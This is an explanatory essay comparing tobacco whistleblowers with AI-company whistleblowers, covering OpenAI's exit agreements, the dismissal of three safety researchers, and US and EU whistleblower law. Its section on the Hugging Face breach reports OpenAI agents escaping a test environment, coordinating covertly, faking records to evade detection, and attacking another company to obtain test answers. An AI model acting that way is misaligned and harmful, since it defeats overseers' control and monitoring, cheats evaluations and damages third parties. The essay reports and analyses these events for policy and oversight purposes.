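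A Senate bill would have raised the price of the settlement by $147.5 billion, to $516 billion, and given the FDA authority over tobacco. R.J. Reynolds rejected it in April 1998, two days after the industry lost its fight to keep the privileged documents secret, and the bill died in June. Stawicki (1998), in *Pull Out...impact of Minnesota tobacco trial on national settlement*, reported that Daynard saw a connection between the loss and the rejection. He may have been right, because the companies had less reason to pay for a settlement once the worst documents were coming out anyway. But the higher price is at least as good an explanation.

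If Daynard was right, the disclosures helped defeat what would have been the strongest tobacco law in American history. Many public health experts now consider the bill's failure a historic missed opportunity, according to the publisher's description of Pertschuk's *Smoke in Their Eyes*, a book about the campaign. The November settlement cost the companies a great deal of money, but a writer in The Christian Century complained that it left them free of FDA regulation and probably of any significant action by Congress. The writer thought the companies were unlikely to lose any profits and could make up any losses by selling more cigarettes in Asia and Africa.

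### The racketeering judgment of 2006

The Justice Department filed its civil racketeering suit in September 1999, after its criminal inquiry had failed. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to mislead the public. The UCSF Industry Documents Library dates the suit to 2006, the year of the ruling.

By 1999 the government could use the Minnesota documents, so it no longer depended on what one paralegal had carried out of a law firm. The insiders were still useful as witnesses because DeNoble and Wigand could explain to the judge how the companies had treated their research. The government also had the executives' sworn denials from April 1994.

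The judgment cost the companies little, because an appeal court had ruled in 2005 that the government could not use the racketeering law to make them give up their past profits. But Judge Kessler ordered them to keep adding documents to the Minnesota collection, according to MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006). The settlements have made about 70 million pages public, according to *Open doorway to truth*, a study of the Minnesota trial's legacy. Governments have used the documents to make policy. Cummings and colleagues credit them with the European Union's 2003 ban on calling cigarettes "light" or "mild", because they showed how companies had misled smokers into thinking such brands were safer.

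### The 1994 election and the smokers

The tobacco industry's opponents in Congress lost power soon after the disclosures. In November 1994, seven months after the April hearing, the Republicans won control of the House for the first time in forty years, though most voters were thinking about issues other than tobacco. Henry Waxman lost the chair of his subcommittee, and with it the power to hold hearings. Thomas Bliley, the Virginian who had defended the tobacco companies at the April hearing, became chairman of the full committee. The investigation of the industry stopped, and Waxman's bill on smoking in public places never became law. Congress passed no major law to regulate cigarettes for the rest of the decade.

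Bliley seriously harmed the industry once, in 1998, when his committee subpoenaed the 39,000 privileged documents from the Minnesota case and put them on the internet.

The industry had also become easier for Democrats to attack. The New York Review of Books notes that only three states still grew much tobacco, and that the companies had stopped giving equally to both parties and become mainly a Republican lobby. This helps explain why Clinton was willing to challenge the companies in 1995 when earlier presidents had not been.

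The disclosures had no obvious effect on smoking itself. According to government surveys, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to 25 per cent in 1993. After the leaks it fell more slowly, to about 23 per cent in 2000. Smoking among high-school students rose from about 28 per cent in 1991 to 36 per cent in 1997, while the revelations were in the news. It then fell sharply, after the settlements pushed up the price of cigarettes.

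Even the end of Joe Camel had little to do with Williams or Wigand. R.J. Reynolds dropped the cartoon in 1997 to settle a lawsuit that a Californian had brought in the early 1990s, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services.

The disclosures may have done more to change what people thought of the companies. Many people date the public's hostility from the sight of seven executives with their hands raised, according to the Media Awareness Project's *Jury*, another reposted news report. In polls from March 1997, 70 per cent of Americans wanted the FDA to have authority over how companies sold and marketed tobacco, and 73 per cent wanted Congress to investigate whether the companies had lied. These results come from *Senator Wyden and AMA Join Tobacco-Free Kids in Call for New Congressional* (1997), by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which was campaigning for both measures.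 The document gives no comparable figures from before 1994, so the polls don't show whether the disclosures changed anyone's mind.

### Who deserves the credit

Writers disagree about who mattered most in these events, even when they have read the same book. Publishers Weekly's review of *Cornered* made Gauthier the hero because he had united the country's leading liability lawyers. The Independent's *Monday's Book* put Williams at the center of the story. The New York Review of Books called Scruggs the "true father" of the Senate bill and said the bill had more to do with the power of trial lawyers than with public health.

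The participants tend to credit their own side. Minnesota's lawyers emphasise discovery, and they can quote former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, who called their settlement one of the most significant public health achievements of the past half-century. Matthew Myers, a lawyer for the Coalition on Smoking OR Health, gave Time a more balanced view in 1996, saying that the attack on the industry was better planned, funded and organised than any before it, and came when "disclosures from inside the industry" had left the companies more vulnerable than ever.

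Michael Massing gave the insiders more credit than most, tracing much of the recent press coverage to Wigand and Williams in The New York Review of Books in mid-1996. This worried him, because he thought Wigand was running out of things to tell and the campaign might soon collapse. He also dismissed the historian Richard Kluger's suggestion that the companies might accept regulation in return for protection from lawsuits, because he thought they would "fight to the bitter end". About a year later they agreed to roughly such a deal. Massing was right that the press depended on a few insiders, but he underestimated the lawyers, who were about to obtain thousands of times as many documents as Williams had copied.

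The attorneys general probably deserve the most credit for the settlement money, since they brought the cases. Hubert Humphrey III, Minnesota's attorney general, also deserves much of the credit for the release of the documents, because he refused to join the talks that led to the national deal of June 1997. If he had settled then, there would have been no trial in Minnesota, and the companies might have kept the 39,000 privileged documents secret.

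## Warnings and dismissals at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Brown and Williamson got Jeffrey Wigand to sign a stricter confidentiality agreement by cutting off his severance pay and his family's medical cover. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used departing employees' shares to put similar pressure on them until its exit documents leaked in May 2024.

### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earn over several years. Employees who resign normally keep the equity they have already earned, which is called "vested" equity. At OpenAI, they could lose it if they refused to sign exit papers. These papers included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, even if the criticism revealed no secrets.

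An ordinary confidentiality agreement restricts less than the exit papers OpenAI gave departing employees. Victor DeNoble could not discuss his experiments at Philip Morris, but he could have told anyone that smoking causes cancer, because the Surgeon General had already said so. A former OpenAI employee who signed the exit papers could not safely repeat even a criticism of the company that newspapers had already published. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story in *Vox*, reported that signers could not acknowledge that the agreement existed.

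Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anybody's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published more documents. Some, signed by Altman, came from the company that held the employees' equity and gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel that equity or stop people from selling it. Others showed that OpenAI had pressed people to sign within seven days. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the clause, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

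OpenAI may well have never cancelled anyone's equity, but this is a weak defence, because someone with $2 million at stake has good reason to sign whether or not the company has ever carried out the threat. Philip Morris made a similar defence when it pointed out that it had never sought an injunction against DeNoble.

OpenAI apologised, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. This took about a week, whereas Brown and Williamson fought over its leaked files for more than a year. OpenAI was in a weaker position because its exit papers had offended the researchers it needed to keep.

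Longterm Wiki summarises an August 2024 letter in which a US senator asked Altman about non-disclosure agreements that allegedly broke the law by discouraging staff from going to regulators. OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The senator asked for records of any changes to the agreements and of employees' requests to disclose information.

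### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a rival developer, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

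The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes the letter's aim as letting researchers raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation. It asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or to punish such criticism by withholding equity;
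- to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last promise in the letter was the most demanding, because it would have let an employee decide that the proper channels had failed and then publish the company's secrets. The first was easier to grant, and OpenAI had in effect granted it two weeks earlier. But even if companies had agreed to everything in the letter, these would have been only promises, which a company could interpret for itself when a dispute arose.

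### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

The dispute of October 2026 began with a security failure. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. It suspected an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that it had been testing the agent. According to a letter to Altman from Rep. Casar's office (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test environment through an unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face because it might have had the answers to the test.

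OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research studies AI safety. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three.

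OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October the three published a four-page letter in reply. The next day OpenAI confirmed the dismissals again, calling them the result of a "breach of trust". It added that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also said it had acted after a "thorough investigation" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

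OpenAI gave no details in public. The researchers did say what OpenAI had told each of them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Jasmine Wang | She had opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |
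| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between AI companies and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Some of these details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers and sided with the three.

Nobody seems to dispute that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, or that OpenAI's stated objection was to how the three researchers had handled information. The researchers and OpenAI disagree about whether any confidential information left the company without permission. The researchers say they never gave any to outsiders and did not leak a story about how hard OpenAI's new model, Astra, was to monitor. The two sides also disagree about whether contact with safety groups was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI told Forlini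 that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about sensitive information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people whose outside contacts annoy it. To find out whether this happened, an outsider would need to know which information OpenAI objected to, which rule covered it, and whether other employees had broken the same rule and kept their jobs.

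Later reports made OpenAI's suspicions clearer but did not settle whether there had been a leak. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Deleting messages automatically is a sensible precaution for a leaker, but also for anyone who works in security. If the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether there was a leak.

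OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A rival or a hacker could use such details, whereas leaked tobacco memos were dangerous mainly to the companies that had written them.

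OpenAI published nothing like Brown and Williamson's dossier on Wigand. This was much better behavior, but it also left reporters with almost nothing to check.

The researchers said that the way OpenAI had carried out and explained the dismissals was making their former colleagues "afraid to speak". Such fear is hard to measure, since frightened employees are unlikely to tell a reporter about it. It would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff who talk to evaluators as part of their job do not know what the three did wrong and so cannot be sure how to avoid it.

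OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues say the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Employers can find it just as hard to disprove the accusation.

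### What House Democrats asked

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led most of the questioning. On 10 August he and 28 other House members sent OpenAI 23 questions about the breach. They asked when OpenAI had found out, whether it had been monitoring the agents, and how often its models had got onto the internet without permission. The sixth question was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident.

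OpenAI answered on 31 August, largely by citing its own presentation and blog post, as well as reports by METR and others. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient. He pointed out that the investigators had only six days of supervised access, did not see everything the models wrote, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July.

According to the reports, about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. Some faked records to avoid detection. The agents first got past OpenAI's barrier to the internet on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued.

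Casar said OpenAI had still not disclosed how often its models had broken out before, whether it had shared information about the incident with any government agency, or how it had rated the models' danger under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that is supposed to determine which safeguards a model needs. According to Casar, the company had also neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

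On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissal of the three, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer the letter's eleven sets of questions.

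It also contained a possible answer to the sixth question from August. Citing the *New York Times*, the Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's August response did not mention these warnings. If the report is right, the company left out the most embarrassing part of its answer, which only insiders could have revealed.

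The same day, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is evidence that the new monitors are better, and it suggests that the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring.

### Why the chief executives did not have to testify

Henry Waxman could bring seven chief executives before him in 1994 because he chaired a subcommittee and his party controlled the House. Casar chaired no subcommittee and was in the minority. In a separate letter of 10 August to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked for immediate public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would "answer questions under oath". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that members of the minority cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue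 a subpoena. Those powers belonged to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting productive, and favoured light-touch regulation.

In September Johnson was still largely deferring to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). President Trump opposed new controls and had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". But Republican Andy Ogles, who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, joined its senior Democrat in asking OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. A briefing is not televised, and the company can choose what to say in it.

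Altman had testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, but he did so voluntarily and long before these incidents. New York City tried to fill the gap with a council hearing on AI safety bills on 5 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the council's speaker invited AI company representatives and Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs*, Edwards (2026) described the companies' witnesses as evading the council's questions about safety.

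*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will have subpoena power from 3 January 2027. That removes the obstacle Casar faced in August, but the new committee chairs may not use the power as Waxman did.

### Are AI companies like tobacco companies?

Several writers compare AI companies to tobacco companies. Guest (2026) argues in *We've been here before!*, which is illustrated with an old cigarette advertisement, that companies have often lied to sell their products and that there is good reason to think AI companies are "*knowingly* misleading us". Stan (2026) makes a narrower comparison, based on litigation, in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Florida had sued OpenAI, the chatbot company Character.AI had settled claims against it, and courts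 had refused to let chatbot makers use Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Stan's comparison is easier to defend because it does not depend on what executives privately believe, and because state lawsuits did the most to open the tobacco companies' files. Guest's comparison has to account for an obvious difference between the two industries, though few people seem to have rejected it in print.

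In 1994 the tobacco executives denied a harm that scientists had established through decades of research on smokers. In September 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI were asking for more government oversight of their own industry. The positions of industry and government were nearly the reverse of those in 1994. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News described a technology sector that was warning of threats to humanity's existence and a government that was reluctant to act.

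Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which is about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Philip Morris is very unlikely to have let its head of research publicly agree with DeNoble in this way. Coxon still gave up equity to leave, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

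Many of the dangers the AI executives describe are also forecasts. Epidemiologists could count the people who had already died of lung cancer, but nobody can count the victims of a future AI catastrophe. An executive who doubts such a forecast may be wrong, but he is not denying an established fact, and making a forecast is not a confession. The Hugging Face breach, however, had already happened, so investigators could study the records.

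Critics distrust the warnings for other reasons. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called them "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in the companies' favour, and wanted the companies held liable under existing laws. The campaign group Public Citizen accused the companies of hypocrisy for warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). These criticisms may be fair, but Gebru and Public Citizen accuse the companies of insincerity about the remedy, not of hiding the danger.

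The tobacco companies' history is a better reason for caution. Addison Yeaman foresaw that a warning on cigarette packets would help his company argue that smokers had accepted the risk. A company can warn about a danger in general and still benefit from saying little about particular failures. The same legal defence would not work well here, however, because Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

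### What an insider could still reveal

The Yeaman memo contradicted the company's public position, but a leaked memo in which an AI executive called the technology dangerous would add little to what the same executive tells reporters. An AI insider is more likely to reveal something new about specific events, and the record of 2026 suggests which kinds of information are hardest to get without an insider.

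| Kind of information | Example from OpenAI | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on another company | The breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it first |
| An undisclosed incident | Agents took over a German wiki | Independent researchers found it |
| A test result | The new Astra model is harder to monitor | OpenAI published it |
| A failure during tests | Monitoring systems were disconnected | Reuters reported it, and OpenAI had not confirmed or denied it by September |
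| An internal warning | Two employees said monitoring was inadequate | The *New York Times* reported it |
| A safety rating | The danger level of the models in the breach | OpenAI had not disclosed it by September |

Outsiders can find some incidents because agents that escape leave traces on other people's computers. OpenAI reportedly knew about the German wiki for weeks or months before researchers exposed it, and by early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. Smokers had no such way to discover DeNoble's rat experiments. Insiders are most valuable for revealing what leaves no trace outside the company, such as a test that goes wrong internally or a warning that an executive ignores.

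AI companies have also made public promises that insiders can check their conduct against. According to the August letter from Casar's office, OpenAI released a model in February 2026 without certain safeguards that its Preparedness Framework prescribed, although it had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI justified this by saying that the model could not act independently for long periods, but acknowledged that it lacked robust tests of that ability. Outsiders could see that this reasoning was weak, but only someone at OpenAI could say whether its own researchers had believed it.

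Koch's article gives a more recent example. On 12 September Altman said that giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed its technical contact for METR. This looks bad, but it does not show that OpenAI broke the promise, because a company can work with an evaluator and still restrict what its staff may send. The messages between Korbak and METR would be much better evidence.

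Bodies other than Congress could also ask for them. Nolan reports that by early October, California's attorney general had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

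## Legal protection for AI employees who disclose

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken a law. The "Right to Warn" letter complained that a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that finds in a routine test that its best model, with a little trickery, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple vital infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Hurrying to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get round, and misrepresents the results in public. After a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might find that the company had committed a crime. But an employee who took the results to a government agency beforehand could not be sure that the company had done anything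 illegal, and might be legally fired for it.

The general rule has exceptions. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and New York gives private employees similar protection. A 2013 federal law does the same for employees of government contractors. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2013 law only as a model for new legislation, but it may already help staff at AI companies that sell to the government. It is unclear how far courts would apply it to a danger unrelated to a federal contract.

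### Protection in 1994

Private employees had even less protection when Jeffrey Wigand and Victor DeNoble spoke out. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covered only government workers. Other federal laws protected whistleblowers only on particular subjects, such as workplace safety, nuclear power and fraud against the government. In most states a company could dismiss an employee for almost any reason, and courts made only narrow exceptions for dismissals that violated public policy. Wigand would have had trouble naming a law that Brown and Williamson broke by putting coumarin in pipe tobacco.

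Congress has since added protections one industry at a time. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, published by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists laws on food safety, corporate fraud, money laundering and taxes, all passed after 1994. The corporate fraud law, Sarbanes-Oxley, followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. No federal whistleblower law deals specifically with AI.

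### The rules in force

An AI employee in December 2026 has to work out which of several laws applies.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee in the state | A violation of federal, state or local law | A government agency, or a suitable person inside the company | A claim for lost pay and other damages |
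| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or a suitable person inside the company | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
| Federal securities laws | Mainly employees of public companies and their contractors, and people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Fraud on shareholders and other securities violations | The SEC and, in some cases, Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement and back pay, sometimes doubled |
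| Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | Employees, contractors and consultants | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no job protection |
| European Union rules | Employees, contractors, trainees and others | A breach of the EU's AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Remedies under national law |

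### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the only law in the table that American legislators wrote for AI employees. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".

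The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A model that helps a human hacker do $50 million of damage falls below the threshold, and probably doesn't count as acting without meaningful human supervision.

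Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold. But employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, whether or not anyone is in danger, and the law prohibits some kinds of concealment. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also follow its published safety policy, summarise its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Hiding one of the very largest dangers will therefore often be illegal even if creating it is not, which partly closes the gap that the letter's signatories complained about.

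The definition of a covered employee has attracted the most criticism. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final text covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That would include most safety researchers, but probably not an engineer who notices a problem while working on something else. It also excludes contractors.

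Narrow definitions have hurt whistleblowers before. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many of them because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary rather than the public company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to fix this. The damage should be smaller in California, where engineers outside the safety team can still report violations of SB 53 under the state's general whistleblower law. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that this law already protects any employee who reports illegality. These engineers lose protection only if they report a danger that breaks no law.

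Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for requiring that employees be told their rights and for protecting reports made inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, update the employee every month on the investigation and inform directors every quarter. The company does not have to show a report to a director it accuses.

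SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal is frightening other employees. But the company can still dismiss someone for unrelated misconduct, so many cases are likely to depend on whether the misconduct was real, which is what OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 disagree about.

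### Silencing agreements and trade secrets

A confidentiality agreement can keep employees quiet even if no court would enforce it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2026 that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter people because they do not know the agreements are unenforceable.

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from imposing agreements that impede people from contacting the commission. The SEC can enforce the rule without finding anyone who kept quiet because of an agreement. It brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 similarly bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

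Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC, not with other regulators or the press. National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that AI employees can use Dodd-Frank if, for example, a company violates securities laws in marketing its technology or raising money from investors. A company might well have violated those laws if it told investors that its model had passed a safety test it had failed, but it might not have if it said nothing about the test. Whistleblowers who qualify can also receive a share of large penalties, and Bullock and Arnold put the total the SEC has paid at more than $2.2 billion.

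A company can also sue an employee for revealing trade secrets, which can include test methods and details of how a model works. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from such claims to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so the immunity, like most whistleblower laws, does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. It also does not excuse breaking into a system to get the information. A researcher who received a test result at work is therefore much safer than one who searched a colleague's files for it, as Merrell Williams searched his employer's files.

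### What Europe protects

In August 2026 the European Union extended its 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks to the public, and report serious incidents. A European employee who reports that their company ignored a dangerous test result is therefore probably reporting a breach of law. In most of the United States, developers have no comparable duties, so it is harder for an employee to describe the same danger as a breach of law.

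The directive covers many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees and volunteers. If an employee is harmed after making a report, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive also protects people who go to the press, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act within three months, or six in some cases. An employee can go public sooner if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if the authorities are unlikely to deal with the problem.

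Each EU country has written the directive into its own law, so remedies differ. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, runs a reporting channel that Gitau and colleagues describe as the world's first to specialise in AI. Someone who works in San Francisco can use the channel, but would probably struggle to get an American court to enforce European protection against dismissal.

### The federal bill

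In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five other senators of both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and contractors across the country who report any of three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

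AI employees could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a suitable person inside the company. Employees who won a retaliation case would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force employees into private arbitration first.

The bill would close most of the gap, because a substantial danger does not have to be catastrophic or illegal. But Gitau and colleagues say the phrase "appropriately respond" has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and would require the employee to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had nothing to report. In the case Bullock and Arnold imagine, it would point to its safeguards.

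The bill also does not say whether lost pay includes equity, which makes up roughly half of an engineer's pay at Anthropic, according to figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. Foreign employees who lose their jobs can also lose the right to live in the United States. Gitau and colleagues propose two years of renewable work permission for whistleblowers in that position.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no action on it since its introduction. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had got only as far as committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).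 Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. If this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 without passing Grassley's bill, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Would Congress override California?

Grassley's bill contains nothing that would override state law, but two broader proposals from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override some of it.

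The first, a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act, would block some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The contents list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and that whistleblower standards belonged at the federal level, according to the news syndicate ArcaMax. National protections would therefore probably replace those in SB 53. This might help contractors and employees in other states, but Californians could lose protection if the national version were weaker.

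The second proposal, the FRONTIER Act, dates from July. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, lists three areas this would affect: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Whistleblower protection is not among them, so SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive. But if Congress also displaced California's existing transparency rules, employees there would have fewer violations to report.

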